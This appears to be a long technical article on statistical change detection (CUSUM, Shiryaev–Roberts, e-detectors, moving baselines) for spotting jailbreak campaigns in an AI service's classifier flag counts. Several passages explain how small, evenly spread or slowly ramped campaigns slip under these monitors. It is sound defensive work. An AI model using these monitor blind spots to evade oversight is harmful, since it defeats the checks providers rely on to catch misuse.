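A second CUSUM can detect falls in the count, which may mean that attackers have switched to a method the classifier misses. If it is tuned for a drop of 80 flags a day, its allowance is 4,960, and it accumulates evidence when counts are below that. A typical day after the drop adds 0.64 units, so the total takes about nine days to reach 5.9.

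### The shortest possible delay

In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed a strict way to compare detectors. For a detector that raises its alarm at time T, Lorden considered every possible change point ν and every possible series of observations before it, and took the worst average delay:

d(T) = the largest value of E[(T − ν)⁺ | observations up to ν].

E is the average, and the plus sign means an alarm before the change counts as zero delay. Lorden's criterion is to minimize d(T) while keeping the average run length, the mean time between false alarms, at γ or more. For CUSUM, the worst case is a campaign that begins when S is zero.

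Lorden showed that CUSUM's worst-case delay is close to the shortest possible when γ is large. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal for every γ above 1, meaning that no other rule with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay. His proof assumes that the observations are independent and that the provider knows both distributions.

The size of that delay is roughly

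delay ≈ ln γ / D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence that each observation provides after the change. The detector needs about ln γ units of evidence and receives D units a day. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, point out that the approximation assumes a fixed change, not one that an adversary has chosen with γ in mind.

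With γ at one year, a campaign that adds 200 flags a day has a D of 3.95 and a delay of about 1.5 days. One that adds 50 has a D of 0.25 and a delay of about 24 days. A campaign a quarter of the size takes 16 times as long to detect because, for small changes, D is close to a²/(2m₀), where a is the number of extra flags a day.

By the same formula, making false alarms rarer adds fairly little delay. Going from one a year to one every ten years requires another ln 10, or 2.3, units of evidence. That adds about 0.6 days to the delay for the larger campaign and nine days for the smaller one.

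Improving the classifier can help more than improving the detector. If the provider cut mistaken flags by three quarters and still caught the same attempts, the imaginary service would have about 1,320 flags on an ordinary day. D for the smaller campaign would rise from 0.25 to 0.94, and the approximate delay would fall from 24 days to a little over six, a larger gain than any detector could achieve with the original counts.

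### How far to trust the formula

These first-order values become accurate only as γ grows very large. At realistic settings they can be too high or too low. Weak changes usually take less time to detect than the formula suggests, because the threshold ln γ is stricter than necessary. On the imaginary service, a CUSUM tuned for 50 extra flags with a threshold of 5.9 would produce a false alarm only about once in nine years. Lowering the threshold to 3.7 raises the false alarm rate to one a year and cuts the average delay from 23 days to 14.

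Lee and Xie (2026), in *Quickest Change-point Detection in Generalized Linear Models with Variational Estimation*, found a similar gap in simulations with Poisson counts and a mean of 1,000 steps between false alarms. For a change with a D of 0.08, the formula gives a delay of 86 steps, but a CUSUM given the exact size of the change took 43.9 steps. For a D of 0.02, the formula gives 345 steps, but the simulated delay was 114.3.

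The formula slightly underestimates the detection delay for a large campaign. A CUSUM tuned for 200 extra flags and set to one false alarm a year needs a threshold of about 4.2. It takes 1.7 days on average to detect the campaign, compared with the formula's estimate of 1.5. The delay is longer because the sum is updated only once a day and usually overshoots the threshold by some way when it crosses.

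Real data can depart from the formula much further. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied change detection within single answers, where the change point is the moment a language model starts to make things up. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the formula gave a minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took an average of 11 to 13 tokens in the cases they caught, which were fewer than a third of the total.

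Itkin attributes much of the gap to the score that the detector added up. If a score is not the true log-likelihood ratio, the delay is about ln γ / I, where I is the evidence the score provides and is never larger than D. In Itkin's experiment, the score provided less than a quarter of the evidence in the data. The formula also applies only if the score is negative on average before the change and positive afterwards. If a campaign is smaller than expected, a CUSUM's average score can fail to become positive after the change.

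### Campaigns of the wrong size

In general, a CUSUM accumulates evidence steadily only from campaigns larger than about half the size it is tuned for. If the provider tunes it for 200 extra flags a day and a campaign adds only 50, the average count rises to 5,050, still below the allowance of 5,099. Each day of the campaign contributes an average of −1.94 units, so the sum keeps returning to zero, and the alarm goes off only if chance produces a run of high counts. At the guaranteed threshold of 5.9, this takes about three months on average. Even a campaign that adds 100 flags a day gives the sum almost no upward drift.

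The next table compares average detection delays when each option produces about one false alarm a year. The calculations assume that each campaign starts with the sums at zero and that counts vary only by chance. Real counts vary more from day to day.

| Detector | 200 extra flags a day | 100 extra flags a day | 50 extra flags a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart chart, limit at 5,197 | 1.9 days | 12 days | 52 days |
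| CUSUM tuned for 200 | 1.7 days | 7 days | 36 days |
| CUSUM tuned for 50 | 2.7 days | 6 days | 14 days |
| Both CUSUMs, each set to one false alarm in two years | 1.9 days | 6 days | 17 days |

For the largest campaign, CUSUM barely improves on the fixed limit, because its 200 flags are nearly three standard deviations, so a single day is often enough to detect it. Adding up evidence helps more with smaller campaigns. A chart tuned for a campaign of 50 takes one extra day to detect a campaign of 200, while a chart tuned for 200 takes three extra weeks to detect a campaign of 50. A provider that is unsure what size to expect should therefore tune for a small campaign.

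Running both charts loses very little performance in either case. This is the simplest way to handle a change of unknown size, and statisticians have developed three more general methods.

A mixture detector takes a weighted average of the likelihood ratios for a range of possible campaign sizes. A campaign of any size in the range raises the average, and the provider can give more weight to the sizes it considers most likely.

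The generalised likelihood ratio, or GLR, uses whichever size fits the data best. For every possible starting day, the provider needs only the actual number of flags since then, A, and the number expected in ordinary times, B. If A is larger than B, the best-fitting campaign multiplies the usual rate by A/B, and the evidence for it is

A·ln(A/B) − (A − B).

A total of 50,500 flags over ten days, against an expected 50,000, gives 2.5 units of evidence. If the excess continues at the same rate, the evidence passes 5.9 after 24 days. A GLR detector needs a somewhat higher threshold than a CUSUM tuned for the right size, because trying many sizes makes a good fit by chance more likely.

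GLR can take a lot of computation because the number of possible starting days keeps growing. *Poisson-FOCuS* (Ward, Dilillo and colleagues, 2022) solves this problem for counts. Its algorithm detects gamma-ray bursts on small satellites with very little computing power. It discards any starting time that can never again provide the best explanation and keeps the rest. This is mathematically equivalent to checking every possible length of burst, and it takes about half the computation of the older method, which checks only a few lengths.

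Astronomy also provides evidence that checking for many kinds of change is useful. Ward and colleagues cite the Fermi satellite's burst monitor, which recorded 953 bursts in its first four years. Of these, 135 triggered the monitor only over time windows that an earlier instrument's software had not checked, mostly windows longer than its maximum of about one second. The bursts that needed longer windows were, like a small jailbreak campaign, too weak to stand out over a short period.

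Window-limited methods estimate the change from recent observations only. They are useful when a change could take many forms and no shortcut like Poisson-FOCuS exists. Lee and Xie's version estimates the change from the latest observations (32 in the main comparison), uses that estimate to score the next observation, and only then adds that observation to the window. Scoring comes first because an estimate that already included the observation would always fit it too well, which would cause more false alarms.

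In Lee and Xie's simplest simulations, this method took 49.3 steps to detect a change with a D of 0.08, compared with 43.9 for a CUSUM given the exact size of the change and 57.8 for an EWMA. For a weaker change, with a D of 0.02, the delays were 155.3, 114.3 and 194.9 steps, respectively. Not knowing the size added 12% to the delay for the stronger change and 36% for the weaker one. When the change could occur in two directions instead of one, a mixture detector found the weakest change in 192.3 steps, compared with 205.1 for the window-limited method. A short window of weak evidence gives a poor estimate of the change, so averaging over the possible changes can work better than choosing one.

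### Shiryaev–Roberts and fair bets

CUSUM bases its sum on the most likely starting day. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which Albert Shiryaev and S. W. Roberts developed separately in the 1960s, adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting days:

R(today) = (1 + R(yesterday))·e^ℓ.

R starts at zero, and the alarm goes off when it reaches γ. R behaves like the money of a gambler who adds one coin to the table every day and bets everything there that a campaign is under way. Each day's result multiplies the money on the table by e^ℓ. If there is no campaign, this factor averages 1, so the bets are fair and the expected total, in coins, equals the number of days so far. On average, then, the total takes at least 365 days to reach 365 by luck alone. During a campaign the bets are favourable and the total grows quickly.

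Shiryaev–Roberts is optimal in a different situation from CUSUM. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky describe a monitor that runs for a long time and restarts after each false alarm, with a real change occurring only in the distant future. In that setting, Shiryaev–Roberts has the shortest average delay of any procedure with the same average run length. A provider's position is closer to this setting than to Lorden's worst case. But both procedures come close to the best possible delay when false alarms are rare, so the choice between them matters much less than the size of change the provider tunes them to detect.

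### E-detectors

All the procedures so far assume that the provider knows the distribution of ordinary counts. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, showed how to guarantee a false alarm rate with less information. An e-detector is a running quantity M that is never negative and that satisfies

E[M at time τ] ≤ E[τ]

in ordinary times, for every rule τ that decides when to stop using only the data so far. If the alarm goes off when M reaches γ, the average time to a false alarm is at least γ, because M cannot be expected to exceed the number of days that have passed.

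The gambler's total in Shiryaev–Roberts is an e-detector, but the bets don't have to be likelihood ratios. The provider can replace e^ℓ with any factor that is never negative and that averages at most 1, given everything observed so far, when nothing has changed. Suppose auditors give exchanges a harm score x between 0 and 1, and the provider knows only that the ordinary average is at most m. A suitable factor is

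1 + c·(x − m),

where c is between 0 and 1/m. If the average is at most m, the factor averages at most 1 regardless of the shape of the distribution. Shin and colleagues used this approach on the results of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, assuming little more than a maximum winning or losing margin of 80 points. Their detector found an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team.

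The average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so a provider can run five, tuned for campaigns of different sizes, and apply the usual threshold to their average. This requires at most an extra ln 5, or 1.6, units of evidence. By the first-order formula, that extra evidence adds 0.4 days to the delay for a campaign of 200 flags a day and about 6.5 days for one of 50.

E-detectors also protect against early false alarms, which a long average run length does not necessarily prevent. For example, a monitor that has a 50% chance of a false alarm on its first day, and otherwise raises one after two years, has an average run length of about a year. Ramdas (2026) proves in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* that an e-detector with threshold γ has at most a t/γ chance of a false alarm in the first t days. If γ is one year, the chance in the first 30 days is at most about 8%.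 This guarantee makes little difference for CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts with independent data, because their false alarms are then spread fairly evenly over time. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky warn that false alarms may not be spread this way when observations depend on each other.

Some providers might prefer to limit the chance of ever having a false alarm, however long the monitor runs. This is a much stricter requirement. Shin and colleagues meet it by giving later starting days smaller stakes, but the detection delay then grows with the time the monitor has run before the change.

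Weaker assumptions also lead to longer delays. One reason is the cautious threshold, which the provider can't safely lower without a reliable model of ordinary traffic. In the example of a campaign of 50, raising the threshold from 3.7 to 5.9 made the delay nine days longer. Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts form in this situation because, with the same threshold and bets, it never raises an alarm later than the CUSUM form.

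The other reason is that vague knowledge of ordinary traffic makes a change harder to recognise. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) shows that D in the delay formula must then be measured from the version of ordinary traffic that most resembles the campaign, among all those consistent with what the provider knows. Suppose the provider of the imaginary service knows only that the ordinary average is no higher than 5,050 flags a day. For a campaign that raises the true average from 5,000 to 5,200, D falls from 3.95 to 2.21 and the approximate delay rises from 1.5 days to 2.7. A campaign that adds only 50 flags a day becomes undetectable, because an average of 5,050 could be ordinary traffic.

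### Monitoring by betting

An e-detector's bets can change over time, as long as each one depends only on earlier data. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, use this to monitor text and images without deciding in advance what to count.

Before each new observation, a learning algorithm proposes a "witness function", a score that it expects to be higher after the change than before. The system computes the score of the new observation and subtracts the average score of a calibration set, a collection of examples from before the change. If the difference is r, the accumulated total grows by the rule

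M(today) = (1 + M(yesterday))·(1 + c·r),

with c small enough to keep the total from falling below zero. The algorithm can then revise its guess. In one version it is a classifier that learns to separate recent observations from older ones. In another, a language model proposes yes-or-no questions, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on restaurant reviews, bird photographs, and AI-drafted clinical notes. In all three, the adaptive monitors generally detected changes sooner than monitors with a fixed score. The language model's questions worked best for the reviews, where the share mentioning atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%. For the clinical notes, where a model update had changed the drafts' whole structure, a classifier using numerical representations of the text was faster. A combination of the two approaches came first or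 second in every test.

The method could help with jailbreak campaigns because a new technique may change the content of flagged exchanges in ways that no existing category captures, and because a question in plain English gives investigators something to look for. But the changes in these tests were far larger than the change from a campaign that adds 200 flags to 10 million exchanges. A provider would do better to apply the method only to flagged exchanges, where such a campaign would make up nearly 4% of the total.

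The false alarm guarantee is also weaker than that of an ordinary e-detector, because it holds only as the calibration set becomes very large, although 30 examples were enough in the experiments. The theory assumes that observations are independent and that the learning algorithm has no access to the calibration set. The language model may identify something that merely accompanies the real cause of a change, so Zhou and colleagues still want experts to interpret the results.

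### Choosing a detector

A provider with one series of flag counts and a good record of ordinary traffic should probably start with CUSUM. It should first decide on the smallest campaign that would justify an investigation, then tune CUSUM for that size. If larger campaigns are also likely and a day's delay matters, adding a second CUSUM tuned for a larger size takes little extra effort. The provider should set the thresholds by simulation or by replaying past traffic, and use ln γ only as a safe starting point.

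An EWMA is a reasonable alternative if the staff want to see a smoothed count in familiar units. In Lee and Xie's simplest simulations, its average delay was within about 3% of a comparable CUSUM's. The Shewhart chart is the easiest to explain and is good enough for large, sudden campaigns, especially with hourly counts. A campaign that adds 2,000 flags a day raises the hourly count by about 83 from its usual 208, or nearly six standard deviations, so an hourly chart would detect it almost immediately. For a campaign of 200 a day, switching CUSUM from daily to hourly counts shortens the delay by only a few hours.

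If campaigns might be almost any size, Poisson-FOCuS covers the whole range with little computation. Window-limited methods are better when the provider watches several measurements at once and doesn't know which of them a campaign will affect. E-detectors make most sense for scores with no convenient distribution, such as audit ratings, or when the provider needs a false alarm guarantee that doesn't depend on a detailed model. Monitoring by betting is worth trying as an additional check on the content of flagged exchanges, but for a simple rise in volume, a count is easier to interpret and has better guarantees.

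The most sensitive of these charts also depend most on an accurate baseline. If traffic grows by 1% with no campaign, the service produces 50 more flags a day, and the CUSUM tuned to detect a campaign that adds 50 flags a day raises an alarm about two weeks later.

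## Setting a baseline when ordinary traffic also changes

Traffic to a language model seldom stays within 1% of its usual level for two weeks. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 6.12 billion requests that one hosting platform received between April 2025 and April 2026. Daily requests grew until late summer and autumn, then declined into early 2026. Weekdays were busier than weekends, and the number of models in use each day rose from under 100 to a peak of more than 400.

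School terms also change traffic. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that students' activity surged during midterms and finals and fell during breaks. In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026), one course chatbot had 59.7% of its semester's use in a single exam week, although a less restricted assistant had no significant spikes. News events, product launches, new models and retrained classifiers also change the number of flags. A provider should therefore expect most of its alarms to come from real changes other than campaigns.

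The weekly cycle alone could make a simple chart useless. If the imaginary service is 20% quieter at weekends, an average of 5,000 flags a day means about 5,300 on weekdays and 4,240 at weekends. The CUSUM tuned for 200 extra flags, with an allowance of 5,099 and a threshold of 150, would raise an alarm on most Mondays.

### What extra variation costs

Counts that vary more than the Poisson distribution allows are called overdispersed. A common model for them is the negative binomial distribution, which *Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection* (2025) uses for disease data. If the mean is μ, its variance is

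μ + cμ².

The first term is the chance variation of a Poisson count, and the second is all other variation. If the imaginary service's daily count varies by 5% beyond chance, c is 0.05², or 0.0025. The variance is then 5,000 + 62,500, and the standard deviation is 260 instead of the 71 expected from chance alone.

For a campaign that adds *a* flags per day, *D* is now roughly *a*² divided by twice this variance. The table uses the first-order formula for the delay, with one false alarm a year, and assumes that the extra variation is independent from day to day.

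| Variation beyond chance | Standard deviation | D for 200 extra flags | Delay for 200 extra flags | Delay for 50 extra flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71 | 3.95 | 1.5 days | 24 days |
| 1% | 87 | 2.7 | 2.2 days | 35 days |
| 2% | 122 | 1.3 | 4.4 days | 10 weeks |
| 5% | 260 | 0.30 | 20 days | 10 months |
| 10% | 505 | 0.08 | 11 weeks | 3 years |

As before, the formula overestimates the delay for weak changes. With 5% extra variation and a threshold set for one false alarm a year, a CUSUM would take about 13 days on average to detect the campaign of 200, which is still far longer than the 1.7 days it takes when only chance affects the counts.

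A provider that ignores overdispersion gets false alarms instead of delays. With a standard deviation of 260, the imaginary service's variance would be 13.5 times its mean, and the original CUSUM would raise a false alarm about every five days. Even in census data whose variance was only 1.22 times the mean, *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) found up to 1.56 times as many false alarms as a Poisson model predicted.

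More traffic doesn't solve this problem, because a 5% swing grows in proportion to the count. This may partly explain why the false positive rate in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* rose substantially with the usual number of cases. Cutting mistaken flags by three quarters helps even more here than it did with chance variation alone. A 5% swing would be 66 flags instead of 250, and the approximate delay for the campaign of 200 would drop from 20 days to less than two.

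### Rates instead of counts

The simplest correction is to monitor the share of exchanges that the classifier flags. If the service handles N exchanges in a day, the evidence from x flags becomes

ℓ = x·ln(r₁/r₀) − N·(r₁ − r₀),

where r₀ is the ordinary flag rate and r₁ is the rate during a campaign. With rates of 0.05% and 0.052%, the allowance is 5,099 on a day with 10 million exchanges and 4,079 on a day with 8 million. Growth and quiet weekends then cause no alarms as long as the kinds of users and requests stay the same.

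The mix of ordinary traffic often changes, which can move the flag rate even when the number of flags stays the same. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied workloads on Alibaba's cloud service and found that 29 of one model's 2,412 clients sent 90% of its requests. Changes in how much the largest clients sent explained most of the shifts in that workload. Suppose the imaginary service has one client that sends 2 million translation requests a day and almost never triggers the classifier. If that client leaves, the service still has about 5,000 flags, but the flag rate rises by 25%, from 0.05% to 0.0625%. The reseller's campaign would have raised it by only 4%.

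A large campaign can also lower the flag rate. If a distillation operation as large as Alibaba's, with nearly 3 million exchanges a day, started using the imaginary service and the classifier flagged none of them, the rate would fall to 0.038%. The provider should therefore chart total volume as well as the flag rate, and calculate separate flag rates for its largest customers.

### A forecast, with the chart run on its errors

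A provider can predict each day's flags from the calendar and monitor only the difference between the prediction and the actual number. Public health agencies do this for infectious diseases. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* describes a method called Farrington Flexible, which usually fits five years of weekly case counts with a trend and a seasonal effect. A version for flags could be

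ln μ = ln N + θ + βt + δ,

where μ is the expected number of flags, N the number of exchanges, θ the usual level, β the trend over time t, and δ an adjustment for the day of the week, holidays or exam periods. Each day's residual is the actual count minus μ, divided by the standard deviation of past forecast errors. The provider then runs the CUSUM on the residuals. If the forecast reduces the unexplained variation from 5% to 2%, the approximate delay for the campaign of 200 falls from 20 days to 4.4.

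A forecast that is too high can hide a campaign. A trend fitted during the growth that Nixon and colleagues recorded in mid-2025 would have predicted far too many requests by early 2026. Using N as an input avoids that error, but a trend fitted to the flag rate can also overshoot. If the forecast is 2% too high, a campaign of 200 extra flags looks like one of 100, which only equals the CUSUM's allowance, so the evidence stops accumulating.

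Earlier campaigns can also inflate the forecast if the provider fits it to data that include them. To avoid this, in *A statistical algorithm for outbreak detection in multisite settings*, Duchemin, Noufaily and Hocine (2023) give past outbreaks less weight when fitting their model. But a provider can do this only for campaigns that stand out in its records.

False positive rates depend heavily on the choice of method. In *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, Bédubourg and Le Strat (2017) ran 21 algorithms on simulated weekly data and found rates from 0.7% to 59.9%. A provider should replay at least several months of its own traffic through a forecast before relying on its alarms.

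### Comparison streams

A provider can't predict a viral news story from the calendar, but the story will probably affect many parts of the traffic at once. The provider can cancel out such shared changes by comparing streams with each other.

Astronomers have the same problem with sunspots, because the true number rises and falls over about eleven years and changes every observing station's count. In *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations*, Mathieu, Lefèvre and colleagues (2021) monitored daily counts from 278 stations to detect when a single station had begun to miscount. They divided each station's count by the median of all the stations, removed slow differences between stations, and ran a CUSUM on what remained. The method found known faults and many previously unknown ones, often caused by a change of observer or equipment.

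Suppose the imaginary service has ten regions with 500 flags a day each, and a shared swing of 5% affects them all. Dividing one region's count by the median across regions removes the swing and leaves a standard deviation of about 24 flags. A campaign that adds 200 flags in that region would raise its count more than eight standard deviations above normal, so the provider would detect it on the first day.

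If the same campaign is spread evenly over all ten regions, however, each gets 20 extra flags, the median rises by the same amount, and the comparison hides the campaign completely. The median is only reliable if the campaign affects fewer than half of the streams. Copied jailbreaks can spread everywhere, so the provider should also compare harm categories, or new accounts with old ones. A universal jailbreak might raise several categories together, so the provider still needs the chart of the overall rate.

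### Resets at known releases

The provider knows the dates of some changes in advance, such as the release of a new model, which may refuse more often, attract different users or write different kinds of answers. One example is the June 2023 update that made answers in public chat logs less toxic. Xie recommends suspending old guarantees after such a break and rebuilding them for the new conditions. In practice, the provider resets the CUSUM to zero and estimates a new baseline.

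With a standard deviation of 260, the average of a week's daily counts has a standard error of 98 flags, nearly half the size of the reseller's campaign. Reducing the error to 50 flags takes about 27 days. Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifiers roughly two months after the model's launch, so a provider that restarts its estimate at every change could spend much of the year without a usable baseline.

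A campaign that begins during those 27 days also becomes part of the baseline. Such a campaign is quite likely because a new model gives people a reason to retry old jailbreaks and look for new ones. The provider can reduce the risk by first releasing the new model to a random share of users and keeping the others on the old one for a few weeks. The old series then continues without a break, and comparing the two groups on the same days shows how much the release itself changed the flag rate.

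### Versioned classifiers and a frozen copy

Replacing a classifier is easier to correct for, because the provider can run the old and new versions on the same exchanges. If the old version flags 5,000 exchanges in a day and the new one flags 3,800, the provider multiplies its forecast by 0.76. One day of overlap gives an estimate of the new level with a standard error of at most about 80 flags, and three days reduce the error to below 50. The provider should record the classifier version with each flag so that analysts can reconstruct the series later.

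The provider can also keep one version unchanged for a long time and use it only for measurement. Running this frozen copy on a random 10% of traffic would produce 500 flags a day, with a standard deviation of about 34 if the underlying variation is 5%. The reseller's campaign would add 20 flags a day, and the delay would be about 33 days instead of 20. The delay less than doubles with a sample one-tenth the size because most of the variation comes from real changes in traffic, which a larger sample would not remove.

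Frozen classifiers gradually become outdated. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of data from 2023 and tested it on the next nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The dataset combined real user prompts with jailbreaks from online forums, and they used votes on a jailbreak website to simulate which methods were popular each day. The average miss rate stayed low, but new methods are the hardest for a frozen classifier to catch.

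Piet and colleagues also retrained the detector every week on its own predictions, without new human labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%. It worked because most jailbreaks in the data changed slowly, and the researchers warn that it would fail against a completely new technique. Weekly retraining would also create 52 classifier versions a year, any of which could shift the flag rate. It is sensible to use the retrained classifier for blocking and the frozen copy for measuring change, and to replace the frozen copy perhaps twice a year after a period of overlap.

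### When one user sends many exchanges

Another cause of overdispersion is that flags come in clusters. A user whose prompt triggers the classifier will often rephrase it and try again, and a faulty program may send the same request hundreds of times.

If accounts behave independently, the variance of the daily total is the average total multiplied by E[m²]/E[m], where m is the number of flags in a day on an account that has any. Suppose 4,000 accounts have one flag each and ten accounts have 100 each. The total is still 5,000, but the variance is 4,000 + 10 × 100² = 104,000, with 96% of it coming from the ten accounts, and the standard deviation is 322.

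Counting flagged accounts instead of flagged exchanges reduces this problem. There are about 4,010 such accounts a day, with a standard deviation of about 63. But a reseller who sends 200 flagged requests through one account adds just one to this count. Counting up to five flags per account per day keeps the standard deviation at about 65, though the reseller would still add only five. The provider therefore also needs the uncapped count, which is noisier.

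Accounts are not always independent either. Nixon and colleagues show that many users of one popular model became active at about the same time. They suggest that related accounts may have been splitting traffic to stay within the platform's limits.

Dependence between days is harder to notice. A product launch or exam period raises the count for a week or more, and CUSUM adds up the surplus from those days. On the imaginary service with 5% extra variation, a CUSUM with an allowance of 5,100 and a threshold of about 1,300 surplus flags has one false alarm a year if the days are independent. If each swing lasts a week instead, the daily counts have the same standard deviation, but the average run length falls from a year to about seven weeks.

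To set a threshold that allows for this, the provider can use block resampling, also called the block bootstrap. The provider draws blocks of consecutive days at random from past residuals, joins them into thousands of artificial years, runs the chart on each, and raises the threshold until false alarms are rare enough. Drawing single days would break up the runs of high counts that cause false alarms. In *Nonparametric robust monitoring of time series panel data*, Mathieu, von Sachs and colleagues (2020) prefer overlapping blocks of a fixed length, because theory shows that their results vary less than those from non-overlapping blocks or blocks of random length.

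Blocks have to be longer than the typical swing in ordinary traffic, which limits how many the history can provide. A year contains only 13 separate four-week blocks, so a threshold set for one false alarm a year is still a rough estimate. If one of those blocks contains an old campaign that nobody noticed, the threshold will also be too high.

### Baselines that move

A popular alternative to this modelling is to calculate the baseline from the most recent weeks, so that it adjusts by itself. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) tested this on groups of AI agents that learn from each other. In the main simulation, five agents answered 50 questions, ten of which had answers that changed over time. A control chart summarised the group's behaviour as one number per step. When its limits were fixed in an early period, the chart raised repeated alarms simply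 because the agents kept learning. The number mostly stayed within limits based on the latest 200 steps.

The researchers then had one agent start giving a planted answer up to 75% of the time. When the agent reached that level within ten steps, the chart raised clear alarms. When the agent took 800 steps, the limits moved with the group's behaviour and the chart mostly raised none. Someone could exploit this deliberately, but a moving baseline also hides campaigns whose organisers are unaware of it. Helm and colleagues prove that a baseline with a window of w steps can detect a sudden, lasting change only during the w steps after it. After that, the window contains only the new behaviour, and alarms are no more likely than before the change. The same applies to a CUSUM with a moving baseline.

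On the imaginary service, a 28-day moving baseline would absorb about seven more of the campaign's 200 extra daily flags each day. After about two weeks, the apparent excess would fall below the CUSUM's allowance of 100. By then the sum would have reached only about 750 on average, so the provider would detect the campaign only if chance variation pushed the sum past the threshold of 1,300. The same chart would detect the campaign in about 13 days with a fixed baseline and about 16 days with a 90-day window.

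A moving window should therefore be several times longer than the expected detection delay. The provider can also leave the most recent four weeks out of the baseline, so that a new campaign doesn't affect the baseline until four weeks after it starts. Both choices make the baseline slower to adjust to harmless changes. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both adapt to all legitimate change and detect every adversary. A provider can overcome this limit only by using outside information, such as release dates and customer records, to judge which changes are legitimate.

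### Several baselines at once

A baseline can also be a set of known conditions, with an alarm only when the traffic fits none of them. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to jailbreak methods. The aim is to raise an alarm when attackers use a method outside the known set, but not when they switch from one known method to another, even though that switch also changes the traffic.

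Their detector, Persist-3, takes the target model's internal representation of each attack prompt and measures how far it is from the typical prompt of each known method. It then compares this distance with those of n calibration prompts from the same method:

p = (1 + number of calibration prompts at least as far away) / (n + 1).

This is a conformal p-value, which is valid without assuming a shape for the distribution. A small p means the prompt would be unusual for that method. For each known method, Persist-3 averages −ln p over the last ten prompts, then takes the lowest of these averages. It raises an alarm if that value is above a threshold three times in a row. Because it uses the lowest average, the prompts must be unusual for every known method to raise an alarm, so prompts from one known method don't raise one just because they don't resemble another.

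Qian and colleagues tested the detector with eleven attack methods and four open-weight models, treating one method at a time as unknown. Each stream had 1,000 attack prompts, and in streams that switched methods, the change came halfway through. In validation, they allowed alarms in at most 1% of streams with a single known method and at most 5% of those that switched between known methods. Persist-3 detected 45.8% of switches to an unknown method. A version called SR-DKW, which feeds the p-values into a Shiryaev–Roberts procedure and uses the whole history, detected 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 test streams with a single known method, and each raised false alarms in fewer than 1% of streams that switched between known methods.

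Longer memory explains much of the difference, since limiting SR-DKW to the last ten prompts reduced its detection rate to 37.7%. Persist-3 has the advantage that prompts from before a switch stop affecting it after 12 new ones. Both should have the most trouble detecting jailbreak methods that are close to a known one. For Persist-3, the correlation between a method's distance from a known one and its detection rate was 0.98. An existing classifier has a better chance of catching a close variant than a new method, which makes this weakness less worrying.

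These streams contained only attack prompts and one method at a time. On the imaginary service, about 98% of flags are mistakes, and many users try different methods on the same day. Even a mixture of two known methods can make Persist-3 raise an alarm, because neither method accounts for all ten prompts. A provider would first have to separate likely attacks from mistaken flags and group the likely attacks by account or similarity.

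The same idea could work for flag counts. A provider could keep separate baselines for ordinary weeks, holidays, exam periods and product launches, and raise an alarm only when recent counts fit none of them. But a campaign that raised counts to the level of an exam period would then cause no alarm. The provider should therefore use the calendar to choose which baselines apply, so that exam-period counts in the middle of the summer holidays still raise an alarm.

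## Setting a false alarm budget across many streams

A provider that keeps a separate chart for each harm category, region, product and large customer soon has hundreds of charts, and one team has to investigate the false alarms from all of them. Harm categories alone can account for many of the charts. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says the company can run several classifiers on Claude.ai at once, each looking for specific types of harm.

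Suppose the imaginary service splits its 5,000 daily flags by ten topics, ten regions and five products, giving 500 streams that average ten flags a day each. Splitting helps when a campaign is concentrated in one stream. If the campaign adds 20 flags a day, it triples that stream's count, and a CUSUM on the stream would usually detect it on the first day. A CUSUM on the total would take about seven weeks, even if the provider tuned it for exactly 20 extra flags a day and allowed one false alarm a year. With 5% extra variation in the total, it would take more than five months.

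### From reviewers' hours to a threshold

The provider can work out its thresholds from the time its reviewers have. Suppose an alarm takes 20 hours to investigate: about eight to read 500 flags at a minute each, and the rest to check releases, customer records and logs. If the team can spend 20 hours a week on alarms that turn out to be false, it can afford one a week. With K streams, h hours per investigation and H hours a week, each stream needs an average run length of

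γ = K·h / H weeks.

For 500 streams this is 500 weeks, or about 9.6 years.

If each stream instead had an ARL of one year, the team would get 500/365, or about 1.4, false alarms a day. That is 9.6 a week, which would take 192 hours of work, or almost five people working full time.

Increasing the run length from one year to 9.6 years raises the safe CUSUM threshold, ln γ, from 5.9 to 8.2. The extra 2.26 units of evidence add about 2.26/D days to the delay. If a campaign stands out from its stream as clearly as the reseller's 200 flags do from the total, D is 3.95 and the extra delay is 0.6 days. With the noisy baseline of 5% extra variation, D is 0.30 and the extra delay is 7.6 days. A longer run length also makes it easier for an adversary to avoid detection by raising the rate slowly.

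The provider can divide the budget unequally. One false alarm a week is 52 a year. If the 20 most dangerous streams, such as those for biological weapons, get one false alarm a year each, the other 480 share the remaining 32 and need an ARL of 15 years instead of 9.6. Those 480 streams then need only 0.45 more units of evidence, which adds a day and a half of delay with the noisy baseline.

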